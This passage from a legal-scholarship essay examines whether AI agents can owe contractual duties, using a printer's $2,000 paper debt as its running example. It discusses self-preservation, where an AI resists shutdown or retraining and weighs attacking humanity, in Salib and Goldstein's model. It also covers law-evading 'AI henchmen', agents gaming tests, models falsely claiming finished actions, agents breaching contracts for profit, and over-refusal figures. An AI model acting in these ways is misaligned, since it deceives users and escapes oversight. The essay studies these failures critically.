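Samir Chopra and Laurence White developed the idea in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They would treat contracting software as its user's legal agent, and they see no conceptual obstacle to making it a legal person. The software might be a dependent person, which acts only through others, as a young child or a company does. A more capable system might become an independent person if it could understand its legal obligations and respond to sanctions. Chopra and White think the choice should depend on whether personhood would be useful. That usefulness needs more support, because a lack of conceptual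 obstacles is no reason to change the law and the mill already has someone who owes it the contractual duties.

Gunther Teubner, a German legal scholar, thinks full personhood goes too far because software generally acts for people and companies, not in its own interest. He instead proposes partial legal capacity, which would give an AI agent only the capacity its job requires, such as the capacity to make declarations that bind its user. German lawyers already use this idea for an unborn child, who can inherit if later born alive.

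Teubner starts from the premise that lawyers can no longer honestly trace every term an AI agent agrees to back to its user's will. That is probably true, but the objective test doesn't require them to. His proposal helps more with breach. German law requires fault for damages, and section 278 of the Civil Code makes a debtor answer for the fault of people it uses to perform its contracts. If software is a mere tool, it has no fault to attribute to the firm using it, so a firm that chose its software carefully might escape damages when the software arranges a delivery late. Teubner would make the firm answer for the software's failure as it would for a human helper's. The printer would owe the $2,000 price either way, because a claim for the price is a claim for performance, which does not require fault.

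Under Teubner's scheme, though, the AI agent's limited capacity would place the duty to the mill, and the liability for breach, on its user rather than on the agent itself.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, defend AI personality as a way to prevent war between humanity and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

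The argument assumes that these systems will have goals that differ at least somewhat from ours, reason strategically, and have at least moderate power to act in the world. Under current law, the systems would be property. An owner would have good reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals only partly matched the owner's, and a system that foresaw this would have good reason to resist. Threatening it with legal penalties would achieve little, because it would already expect to be switched off.

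Salib and Goldstein argue that giving an AI system a right not to be switched off would not reliably help either. People would lose as much from such a right as the system gained, so the system would expect them to withdraw it later. The two sides also could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the contract.

Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary trade instead. If an AI system could make contracts, own property and sue those who injured it, it might design a vaccine in return for computing power. Courts could enforce a bargain of that size. In their model, each exchange earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

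| What the two sides do | Payoffs without contract rights | Payoffs with contract rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, through repeated trade |

A party with something to lose is plausibly less likely to start a fight. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But their model is fragile. It ignores discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and they state that including it would generally only require more exchanges. That is true only if the players are extremely patient. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only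 when *d* is above 0.9994. Trade is worth at most 3,000 to a player that discounts by 0.1% per exchange, so that player does better by attacking a peaceful opponent. The numbers are only illustrative, and more valuable exchanges would make patience less important. But an attacker would presumably also keep what it had already earned, so future trade has to remain worth more than an attack at every stage, including after people have become much less useful to it.

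Salib and Goldstein expect people to stay useful for a long time because of comparative advantage. Even an AI system that is better than people at everything may gain by leaving some work to them, since its own time is better spent on other work. This gives the system a reason to trade with people, but the reason may not be strong enough to keep it from taking what they have.

Contract rights would make peace possible in Salib and Goldstein's model, but each side would also have to trust the other to choose it. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome alongside peace. The payoffs therefore do not support their claim that contract rights could make cooperation the "dominant strategy", meaning the best choice whatever the other side does.

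Even if Salib and Goldstein's argument succeeds, it applies only to AI systems that want things for themselves. The printer's agent is buying paper for the printer, so the argument is no reason to make that agent owe the $2,000.

### AI agents that use the law

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) calls autonomous AI agents de facto "subjects of law" because their conduct either complies with the law or violates it, even if only a person can be liable. In Kolt's main example, a company founder tells several AI agents to research a market, build a prototype and prepare an investor pitch, then leaves them to work on their own. The research agent may break a website's terms of service by copying its data, and the pitch agent may mislead investors about future sales.

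Kolt also expects AI agents to become "consumers of law". The research agent might buy data under a contract and have reason to sue if the seller failed to deliver. It has no standing to sue, although Kolt mentions websites where AI agents can already hire people to act for them.

Something can be a subject of law in Kolt's sense without owing a duty. A lorry with worn brakes does not comply with road-safety rules, but it is the owner who must repair it. Kolt's account is more useful for explaining why an AI agent would comply. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin identified legal duties with the threat of a sanction. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes similarly advised anyone who wants to know the law to look at it like a "bad man" who cares only about material consequences. H. L. A. Hart thought this left out the "internal point of view" of people who use rules as standards for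 judging their own and others' conduct. A printer with that attitude would regard the $2,000 as owed even if it knew the mill would never sue.

Under Austin's approach, a court might confiscate an AI agent's assets, ban it from certain activities, or have it modified or destroyed. Kolt doubts this would work because developers may not want to build agents that can lose business this way, nobody may be able to disable a very capable one, and its motives may differ from those of a person or company. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) answers that an AI agent with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, so the prospect of losing these could influence it. That is plausible for the long-lived systems Salib and Goldstein describe, but less so for a purchasing agent that runs for a few minutes and has no memory of past fines.

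In contract law, however, this objection matters less than it seems, because damages are mainly meant to compensate the injured party. If the AI agent has $2,000 that a court can reach, the mill gets its money whether or not the agent minds losing it.

Hart's approach would be better if it worked. Kolt suggests that an AI agent with the internal point of view might follow the spirit of a rule as well as its letter, and would do so without supervision. But it would be hard to tell whether a developer had built such an agent, because AI agents tend to find ways to score well on a test without having the quality it measures.

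### Whether a debtor needs a mind

Gray saw little point in imposing a duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it. Solum thought such a duty could still serve a purpose. If the law made a tree liable for the damage its falling branches cause, somebody would have it trimmed. Maritime law has long worked similarly, allowing a court to proceed against a ship itself and sell it to pay its creditors. Saying that a ship owes money means that its creditors can seize it, not that the ship will try to pay them.

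A duty normally also guides the debtor. It gives the printer a reason to pay even when keeping the money would be more profitable. A ship's value can cover a claim for breach, but a ship cannot follow a rule. An AI agent, by contrast, can read a contract and work out that a payment is due, but it has no assets to cover such a claim.

Some philosophers would require more than this. P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that holding people responsible involves attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. An AI agent may apologise for a late payment without feeling anything, and if owing a duty requires the capacity for guilt, the agent may be unable to owe one. Solum considers a related idea, that duties exist only where there is a temptation to overcome, so a program that could not be tempted to steal would have no duty not to steal. He points out that God would then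 have no moral duties, which many believers would reject. Contract law does not require temptation either, since a firm that has never considered defaulting still has duties to its suppliers.

Companies are the best test of these views. A company cannot feel guilty, yet its suppliers treat its debts as real. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can form judgments about its options, and has enough control to act on those judgments. These conditions do not include feelings, and an AI agent that can recognise a debt and pay it seems to come close to meeting them. Experiments are needed to establish whether such an agent reliably acts on what it recognises.

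The comparison with companies is limited because companies act through people. AI Frontiers accepts that deterring a company works through individuals who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. Those individuals also understand the company's contracts. So although companies are good evidence that a debtor need not have feelings of its own, they are weak evidence that the law can work when nobody involved has any.

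For a contractual debt, it should be enough that the debtor can follow the rule and answer for breaking it. Common-law liability for breach does not normally require fault. Moral blame may well require more, but the mill is seeking only payment of $2,000.

The law could also give an AI agent duties and very little else. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the legal scholar Visa Kurki's theory that personhood is a bundle of separate elements, none of them essential. Infants can own property and sue through a guardian, but courts do not generally hold very young children liable. American law once did the reverse to enslaved people, punishing them for crimes while denying them the protections of personhood. That history is a good reason for caution about imposing duties without rights, in case AI systems turn out to have interests. A practical difficulty is that an AI agent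 that is not allowed to own anything cannot pay a debt from its own money.

### Capital, insurance and bonds

A legislature could deal with the lack of assets by requiring every AI agent to have some capital. Suppose the printer had to put $5,000 into an account belonging to its agent. The mill could then collect its $2,000. But suppose the agent had ordered 100 deliveries by mistake and refused them all after the market price fell by $500 per delivery. The mill would lose $50,000 and could collect only $5,000 from the account.

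Supporters of this idea often compare it to company law. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because an English private company can start with share capital of £1 and most US states set no minimum. Suppliers protect themselves by checking a company's accounts, asking for payment in advance or demanding a guarantee from its owner.

Solum's suggestion of insurance works better for a trustee's carelessness than for an unpaid bill, because liability insurance does not usually cover a decision not to pay. A payment bond would cover it, because the firm that issues the bond promises to pay the mill if the AI agent doesn't. That firm will normally insist that somebody reimburse it, most likely the printer. The mill would be safer, but the printer would still bear the loss.

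### Which copy made the promise

An AI agent is also much harder to identify than a person or a ship. The printer's agent consisted of a language model, instructions and a record of its messages. By the tenth delivery, the developer may have updated the model, the printer may have changed the instructions, and fifty copies may be running. If every copy owes $2,000, the printer's one debt has become fifty. If only the copy that negotiated owes it, the printer can delete that copy.

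Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would treat AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person or company. A supplier could then look up who was responsible for the agent it was dealing with. This would solve most of the problem without making the agent a legal person, but it would not cover unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues are particularly worried about those that can copy themselves.

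In "How to Count AIs" (2026), Yonathan Arbel and co-authors propose the "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI agents would run. It is meant to solve two separate problems, connecting an AI agent's acts to a human and telling one AI agent from another. The corporation could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It would remain the same debtor when its software changed, just as a company does when all its staff leave.

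This is the best reply to the copying objection, but it changes who owes the duty. The corporation would owe the $2,000, and the AI agent would be more like its manager. A manager who forgets to pay the company's paper bill does not personally owe the money.

Yampolskiy (2018) reports an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that anyone can give a computer system legal personality under existing law. A person founds a limited liability company as its only member, writes an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws. It is uncertain how long such a company would last, because many state statutes dissolve a company after a certain period without members.

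### Whether the deployer could hide behind its AI agent

A deployer might use these arrangements to avoid liability. The printing firm could set up a separate purchasing entity, give it $100, let its software order $20,000 of paper, and leave the mill to sue an entity that can't pay. Liebman warns that AI personhood could protect people from liability for what they create, as corporate personhood already can. AI Frontiers opposes banning AI personhood but lists reduced human accountability among its risks.

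Firms can already limit their liability by using ordinary subsidiaries, and courts hold the owner liable for a subsidiary's debts only in unusual cases such as fraud. A careful supplier will ask the owner for a guarantee. But if software could create such entities in minutes, suppliers would have to check far more of them, often for orders too small to justify the effort.

The simplest safeguard is to make the AI agent liable alongside its deployer, never instead of it. The mill would then lose nothing by dealing with the printer's agent, but it would gain little, since the printer already owes the full $2,000 and probably has more money than its software. The proposal is more useful when there is no deployer to sue, for example because someone released an AI agent and then disappeared. A supplier that had dealt with such an agent would benefit from any fund that a court could seize.

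### State laws against AI personhood

Legislators have shown little interest in this view. UNCITRAL's guide states that automated systems do not have legal personality, and Liebman finds only one jurisdiction that appears to have recognised it. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it released no documents to prove this, and the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

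Several US states have gone further and tried to rule out AI personhood. Idaho was the first, in 2022, with a statute providing that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" shall not be granted personhood. The debate over it was mostly about animals and nature. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids any governmental entity from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

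AI Frontiers counted four states with such bans on 1 September 2026, the other two being North Dakota and Tennessee. That count is probably too high. Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban from its 2023 bill and enacted only a general definition of "person" for interpreting statutes. Tennessee's law dates from 2026. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that the bill excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". A company is not a natural person either, so that wording alone would not prevent an AI agent from having the kind of legal personality a company has.

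More laws may follow. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March, and lists others pending in states such as Ohio and South Carolina. The Missouri House's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from being persons or spouses.

None of these laws helps the printer, which owes the $2,000 in Idaho as it would anywhere else. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI persons, and a later legislature could repeal them. Their effect on algorithmic corporations is less clear. Idaho's statute preserves the status of any corporation or other business entity that state law recognised before 1 July 2022. An ordinary company run by an AI agent is probably safe, because the legal person is the company rather than the software, but a new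 type of entity designed for AI agents might not be.

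## The view that AI agents should be built to keep their commitments

The mill gets the last $2,000 on time only if the printer's AI agent sends it, no matter whom the law makes liable for it. A lawsuit comes too late to change what the agent does, and an escrow program covers only duties that someone can reduce to a payment and a delivery scan. Some researchers therefore want developers to build agents that treat the law, or a promise, as a limit on how they may serve their deployers. This proposal is about how an agent is disposed to act rather than who is liable, so it is compatible with all the other views. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want.

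### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Developers train many AI agents with a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The formula rarely captures everything the developer wants. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle and collect points from targets without finishing the race.

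*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with a familiar problem in economics. Ideally, an employer would write a contract that fixed a worker's reward for every action in every situation, but nobody can, because people don't foresee every situation, some actions are hard to verify, and drafting is expensive. The paper gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties surely don't expect delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Courts and customs fill such gaps with implied terms.

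Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that people would blame her for breaking it and might make her pay. A robot rewarded in the same way would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI agent needs some way to consult the norms of the community it works in and penalize actions that people there would judge wrongful. They don't want developers to program the norms in one by one, since it may be fine to break a vase if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment.

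The printer's instruction to its agent has a similar gap. "Get us a good price on paper" doesn't mention paying the mill, which a human buyer would take for granted. For an agent trained only to minimise spending, an unpaid invoice would count as a saving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial remedy, based on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Paying teachers by test results encourages them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a developer that can't reliably measure how an agent treats suppliers might do well to reward it less strongly for low prices.

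Half of this problem has become much easier since 2018, because a current language model can read the paper contract and explain that the printer owes the money. The other half is getting the agent to act on that knowledge. Penalizing wrongful acts is not quite enough, because an agent that loses 1,500 points for withholding payment but gains 2,000 will still withhold it. Under a constraint, the agent first rules out any action that would break the contract, then chooses the cheapest remaining option.

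### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a constraint of this kind for law in general. They want developers to design AI agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls legal compliance in this scheme a "superordinate design objective", meaning that it ranks above the agent's other aims. O'Keefe and colleagues also want the law to impose duties on the agents themselves without making them legal persons, but a developer could build such an agent even if no legislature imposed those duties.

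O'Keefe and colleagues contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when obedience serves their principals. A henchman avoids wrongs that are easy to detect and trace if its principal would be liable for them. It resembles Holmes's bad man. But O'Keefe and colleagues think it is closer to what David Luban calls a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay for the breach and obstructs anyone who tries to collect.

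This is why liability may not be enough. A henchman buying paper would take into account that the printer is liable for $2,000, but also that the mill probably won't sue over so small a sum. The better it became at predicting which suppliers sue, the more often it could get away with not paying. Regulation by design works like a speed bump, which slows drivers without anyone fining them. The law already does something similar to companies. In Delaware, people can form a corporation only for lawful purposes, and directors who intentionally make it break the law violate a duty to the corporation.

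O'Keefe and colleagues make their strongest case for law-following AI agents in government, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits. They are unsure whether the law should require private firms to use such agents, and which laws the agents should have to follow. They single out central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, but not contract law. The idea is still at an early stage, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to state a consensus.

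### Whether a loyal agent has to breach when breach pays

The printer is $2,000 better off if its agent doesn't pay and the mill doesn't sue. An agent that pays anyway might seem disloyal, because it appears to serve the mill at the printer's expense.

Agency law suggests that loyalty never went that far. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a legal agent need not follow instructions that could expose it to criminal, civil or administrative sanctions. A human buyer who refused to defraud a supplier would not be disloyal. In an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe similarly described an AI motivated to obey the rules whether or not its principal wants it to. The argument is only partly convincing for contracts, though, because a breach is the printer's wrong, and the agent who buys for the printer normally faces no sanction. Holmes even thought the duty to keep a contract was only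 a prediction that a party who broke it would have to pay damages. On that view, a firm that breaks a contract and promptly pays the damages has done all the law requires.

A better reply is that a person, not the agent, should decide whether to breach. If the printer would rather break the contract and pay damages, someone at the firm can make that decision, knowing the firm will be held responsible. A developer could build the agent to perform the contract by default and refer any proposed breach to a person. The printer would keep whatever freedom the law gives it to breach. This would not protect the mill from a dishonest printer, but no agent design could, because the printer can always stop the payment itself.

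Keeping commitments can also benefit the deployer. Mills give credit to buyers they trust and ask others to pay in advance. The printer might therefore choose, before negotiations begin, an agent that will pay even when not paying would be cheaper. But this helps only if the mill can tell what kind of agent it is dealing with. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest digital IDs showing that an agent has met a minimum standard in tests of law-following, and government agents that refuse to deal with agents that can't prove they meet it. They also suggest that a person might be able to undo a disadvantageous contract that an AI henchman had induced. That would make henchmen less attractive to deployers, but it wouldn't help the mill, which wants to be paid under the contract. Without a reliable ID, the printer could deploy a henchman and describe it as trustworthy, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept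 that there may be a market for henchmen.

An agent that keeps commitments must also recognise a genuine dispute. If the tenth delivery arrived damp, the printer might be entitled to withhold part of the price, and an agent that paid every invoice without checking it would serve the printer badly. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents act on a prediction of how a court would decide, provided the prediction does not rely on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. For contracts, developers should add that it must not rely on the mill's reluctance to sue. The agent should predict whether a court would find the $2,000 due if the mill did sue.

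### The parts of a commitment

To apply such a constraint, an AI agent needs a definite record of what its deployer owes. Computer scientists worked out a form for one long before language models existed. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*). The debtor *x* owes it to the creditor *y* to bring about *p*, and *G* is the group whose rules apply and which can settle disputes, such as an online marketplace. Singh also lists what can happen to a commitment:

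- the debtor creates it, usually by saying something;
- the debtor discharges it by bringing about *p*;
- the debtor cancels it, if the group's rules allow that;
- the creditor or the group releases the debtor;
- a new debtor takes it over; or
- the creditor passes it to a new creditor.

Singh left time out of this version for simplicity. Later versions separate the action from the condition that triggers it, and add a deadline. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use six parts, written *c* = ⟨*x*, *y*, *φ*, *α*, *ρ*, *δ*⟩. If payment is due within ten days of delivery, the printer's commitment for the tenth delivery would be:

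| Part | Symbol | The tenth delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | *x* | The printing firm |
| Creditor | *y* | The paper mill |
| Condition | *φ* | The tenth delivery of the agreed paper arrives |
| Action | *α* | Pay $2,000 |
| Time window | *δ* | Within ten days of the delivery |
| Release | *ρ* | The mill, or someone it authorises, gives up the payment |

Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, describe a language for writing commitments with deadlines. In that language, the printer's commitment would look roughly like this:

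```
commitment PayForPaper printer to mill
create Order
detach Delivery
discharge Payment [, Delivery + 10]
  where amount >= 2000
```

The order creates the commitment, but the printer owes nothing until the paper arrives. The commitment then becomes "detached", which means that its condition is met. Payment discharges it. If ten days pass without payment, the printer has violated it. If the contract also set a delivery deadline and the mill missed it, the commitment would expire and the printer would owe nothing. Chopra and Singh translate such definitions into database queries, so a firm could list its overdue commitments from ordinary records of orders, deliveries and payments. Commitments can also refer to one another. In one of their examples, a merchant that fails to ship the goods owes a refund of 110%. Damages could work this way, as a second commitment that arises when the debtor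 violates the first.

Singh's scheme is more permissive than contract law because it lets a debtor cancel a commitment if the group's rules allow it. Under contract law, the printer generally can't cancel its debt to the mill, so the group's rules would have to forbid cancellation for this contract.

A record of this kind does not make anyone pay. In a later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh explains that a commitment is a public relation between two parties, while a goal is private to one. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to all 120 passengers, but it cannot have the goal of seating them all. Singh thinks it is misguided to demand that a model of commitments guarantee compliance. The model gives both parties a standard for judging compliance and leaves the agent's builder to decide whether the agent will comply.

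### Promises that an agent has no means of keeping

An agent can fail to keep a commitment because it promised something it could not do. A chatbot may write "I'll remind you tomorrow" although it runs only when the user sends a message. Tang and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment. The agent may have no tool for the action, it may not be running at the right time, or the action may depend on a person it can't direct. They also count two related failures. In one, the agent claims to have done something it has not done ("Reminder set"). In the other, it promises something that one of its tools could do but doesn't call the tool.

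Such failures matter for contracts because the deployer may still be bound by what its agent promised. Suppose the printer's agent, asking for credit, assures the mill that it will pay on Friday, but nothing is set to start the agent that day. Under the objective test, the mill can rely on those words, so the printer will owe the money on Friday even though its agent won't run to pay it.

Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In one of five setups, the model had no tools. In another, it had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. In the other three, it had the basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass tasks to human staff. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether it could act or remember anything after the conversation.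 The model played either a general assistant or a customer-support agent.

The small models failed in 45.9% of responses when they acted as general assistants with no tools and no information about when they would run. They made empty commitments in 37.2% of responses and false claims in the other 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, failed in only 4.4% under the same conditions, mostly because it told users that it could not do what they asked. Giving the small models a scheduler, but still no information about when they would run, reduced their failure rate to 14.8%.

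The 45.9% figure is a poor predictor of how often agents will fail in real use. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and the small models did especially badly on requests to remember something for next time, nearly all of which came from those templates. The small models failed on 26.2% of requests drawn from a collection of voice-assistant commands when they had no tools or information, counting both roles. An automatic judge also marked some replies as failures that human annotators accepted. Tang and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would lower the 45.9% to no less than 31.5%. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also graded its own answers, but favouritism is unlikely to account for a gap of 40 points.

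Tang and colleagues then tried three fixes: telling the model the facts about when it runs, giving it an instruction card that tells it to call the right tool or admit that it can't help, and checking each finished reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones. Each fix can cause over-refusal, in which a model declines a request it could have carried out. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the small models as general assistants, compared with runs in which they received no information.

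| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Over-refusal, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Card of instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Over-refusal can't occur in the setup without tools, because the model can't carry out any of the requests. Rewriting has the best results here, although it raised over-refusal by 5.0 points in the setup with memory. It leaves the model's tool calls unchanged, so it replaces an empty promise with an honest refusal but schedules nothing. An honest refusal is useful to a mill that has not yet shipped, because the mill can ask for payment first. A printer that wants its bills paid would still be wise to enter the due date in its accounting software rather than rely on the model to follow up.

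### Who can release an agent's promise

An agent that can keep its promise must also notice when the promise has ended. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this in a simulated company chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks a shared AI assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant replies with a promise the researchers wrote. Later, a message about cancelling may come from Alice, a colleague she has named to decide, another colleague, her manager or a bot. It may be a direct cancellation, a hint or a second-hand report that Alice has changed her mind. When the agenda becomes final, the assistant either books the room or doesn't.

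The right response depends on who has what Wei and colleagues call standing, the power to release the assistant from its promise. Alice has standing because the assistant made the promise to her, and so does anyone she names or the company's policy authorises. Her manager does not have it merely by outranking her. An assistant errs if it carries out a promise after a valid release, which Wei and colleagues call override, or drops one because of someone without standing, which they call unauthorised release.

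Wei and colleagues tested six models on 1,080 episodes, after using another 360 to tune their prompts and the judge. Without a written policy on cancellation, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the creditor had directly cancelled it. It would acknowledge the cancellation, then book the room a few messages later. Gemma-4-12B did the same in 39% of runs. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, never did this. They were better at remembering what people had said, but no better at judging who had the authority to cancel. When an ordinary colleague directly told them to drop the promise, they did so in 89% and 83% of runs, mostly without asking the creditor.

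Most models also usually went ahead after the creditor had cancelled if a colleague without standing told them to. Without a policy, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

For the paper contract, acting on an unauthorised release is a more serious error than ignoring a valid one. If the mill gives up the last $2,000 and the printer's agent pays anyway, the printer can ask for its money back. If the agent drops the payment because a lorry driver said not to worry about it, the printer is in breach. Wei and colleagues let the company that runs the assistant decide, through its policy, who may release a promise, which is reasonable when the promise is to one of its own employees. That rule has to change for contracts, because a printer that could decide who may release it from a debt to the mill could authorise itself.

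A one-paragraph policy reduced unauthorised release. Under the policy, only the person who made a request, or someone they named, could cancel it, and the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester. The rate of unauthorised release fell from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 1% for GPT-6.1 Sol, counting hints and bots' messages as well as direct cancellations. The policy did little to stop small models from carrying out cancelled promises. Qwen3.5-9B's override rate, which also counts releases by people the requester had named, fell only from 67% to 62%, and gpt-6-luna's, another OpenAI model, rose from 21% to 49%.

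### Letting the agent keep a ledger

Wei and colleagues next tested which missing information caused each error. On every turn, they showed the models a note stating the open promise and whom it was owed to. The note reduced unauthorised release in most models but increased override in three of the four models where it was common, probably because it still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the note also recorded valid releases, Gemma's override rate fell from 74% to 32% and gpt-6-luna's from 37% to 3%.

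Nobody gives an agent a perfect note outside an experiment, so the researchers had five of the models keep their own ledger, recording each promise, its creditor, whether it was still open and who had changed it. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar records for AI agents that delegate work to one another. These records list the result one agent wants from another, the stage it has reached and what each agent must do at that stage.

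In the table below, unauthorised release is the rate minus how often the model dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. To give a fully correct response, the assistant must also tell the creditor when it acts on someone else's valid cancellation.

| Model | Override, without → with ledger | Unauthorised release, without → with ledger | Fully correct, policy alone → policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
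| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 6% | 9% → 67% | 44% → 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 0% | 33% → 48% | 63% → 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% → 4% | 11% → 55% | 59% → 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% → 24% | −3% → 16% | 35% → 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% → 0% | 22% → 31% | 49% → 83% |

Without the policy, the ledger nearly eliminated override in four of the five models, but it made all five more willing to drop a promise on the wrong person's word. In 42% to 85% of runs, the models recorded a valid release when the message came from someone without standing to give one, and they then acted on their own records. Adding the policy corrected much of this. The ledger and policy together did better than the policy alone in every model, though only gpt-6-luna's improvement is clearly larger than chance variation would explain.

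A developer of purchasing agents should therefore provide both a ledger and a rule about who can authorise changes to it. Even with both, gpt-6-luna got about one case in six wrong. The chats were scripted and in English, and most models ran without extended reasoning. When Wei and colleagues turned reasoning on for the two smaller models with the most override, override fell sharply, but unauthorised release rose in the runs without the rule.

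### Following a duty and valuing it

The agent had nothing to gain by breaking a promise in either experiment, so the results concern whether an agent can follow a duty and don't reveal whether it gives the duty any weight of its own. To follow a duty, an agent must know what it has promised, whether it has the means to do it and whether the creditor still wants it. Qwen3.5-9B was probably not defying Alice when it booked the room she had cancelled. GPT-6.1 Sol respected her cancellations, but without a policy it also dropped promises when directly told to by colleagues who had no right to cancel. It may therefore have been deferring to anyone who cancelled, and not to Alice as the person it had made the promise to.

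O'Keefe and colleagues think developers can leave open the question of an agent's mental state, because they can design the agent to act like someone who accepts the law as binding. That is enough for a creditor as long as the agent pays. But an agent that pays only because of its instructions might stop when they change or when it could save more by not paying. An agent that valued the commitment itself would be more likely to keep paying in situations nobody had tested.

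These agents would be hard to tell apart by their routine purchases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to seek human input might be a sign of its aims, since an agent whose aims differ from its principal's loses more from being corrected. They also note that an agent could exploit such a test by asking only about choices where it has little to lose. A more revealing test would let the agent profit from a breach. Sajja and Zimmermann's agents could profit by breaching their supplier contract, and they frequently did so.

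## Whose knowledge counts for good faith and disclosure

An AI agent can pay every bill on time and still mislead the other side. The mill's agent falsely told the printer's agent that the mill had already reserved the stock. That statement counts as the mill's, but the mill may not have lied, because a lie normally requires someone who knows the truth, and nobody at the mill read the message.

### Why a party's knowledge is the hardest thing to establish

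A court can usually find an offer or a missed payment by looking at what happened, but some duties also depend on what a party knew or intended. In England, under the House of Lords' test in *Derry v Peek* (1889), the printer can claim damages for fraud only if the mill knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. A buyer that accepts a mistaken price loses the bargain if it knew of the mistake. Good faith requires honesty, which also depends on a party's state of mind. A duty to disclose raises the same difficulty, since a party can't reveal a fact it doesn't know.

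A judge can hear a salesman explain a false statement he made, but when an AI agent makes one, the people who might have known the truth took no part in the conversation, and the agent itself may not know anything in the legal sense.

The view that the deployer owes the duty depends heavily on settling whose knowledge counts, because attribution treats the agent's words as the deployer's but doesn't establish what the deployer knew or intended. The view that an AI agent should owe duties itself also depends heavily on this, since a court could not find the agent dishonest without deciding what it knew. Further duties on users and developers depend on it less if they are duties of care, which a firm can breach without knowing that anything is wrong. Escrow programs avoid the problem, but only because they don't enforce honesty. Developers who want agents to keep commitments can set their own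 standard, for example that an agent must never assert what its records contradict, but a court could not use that standard to determine what the deployer knew.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether, and was also its main market-maker, a trader that keeps offers to buy and sell open so that others have someone to trade with. Quoine's program based its offers on prices from other exchanges.

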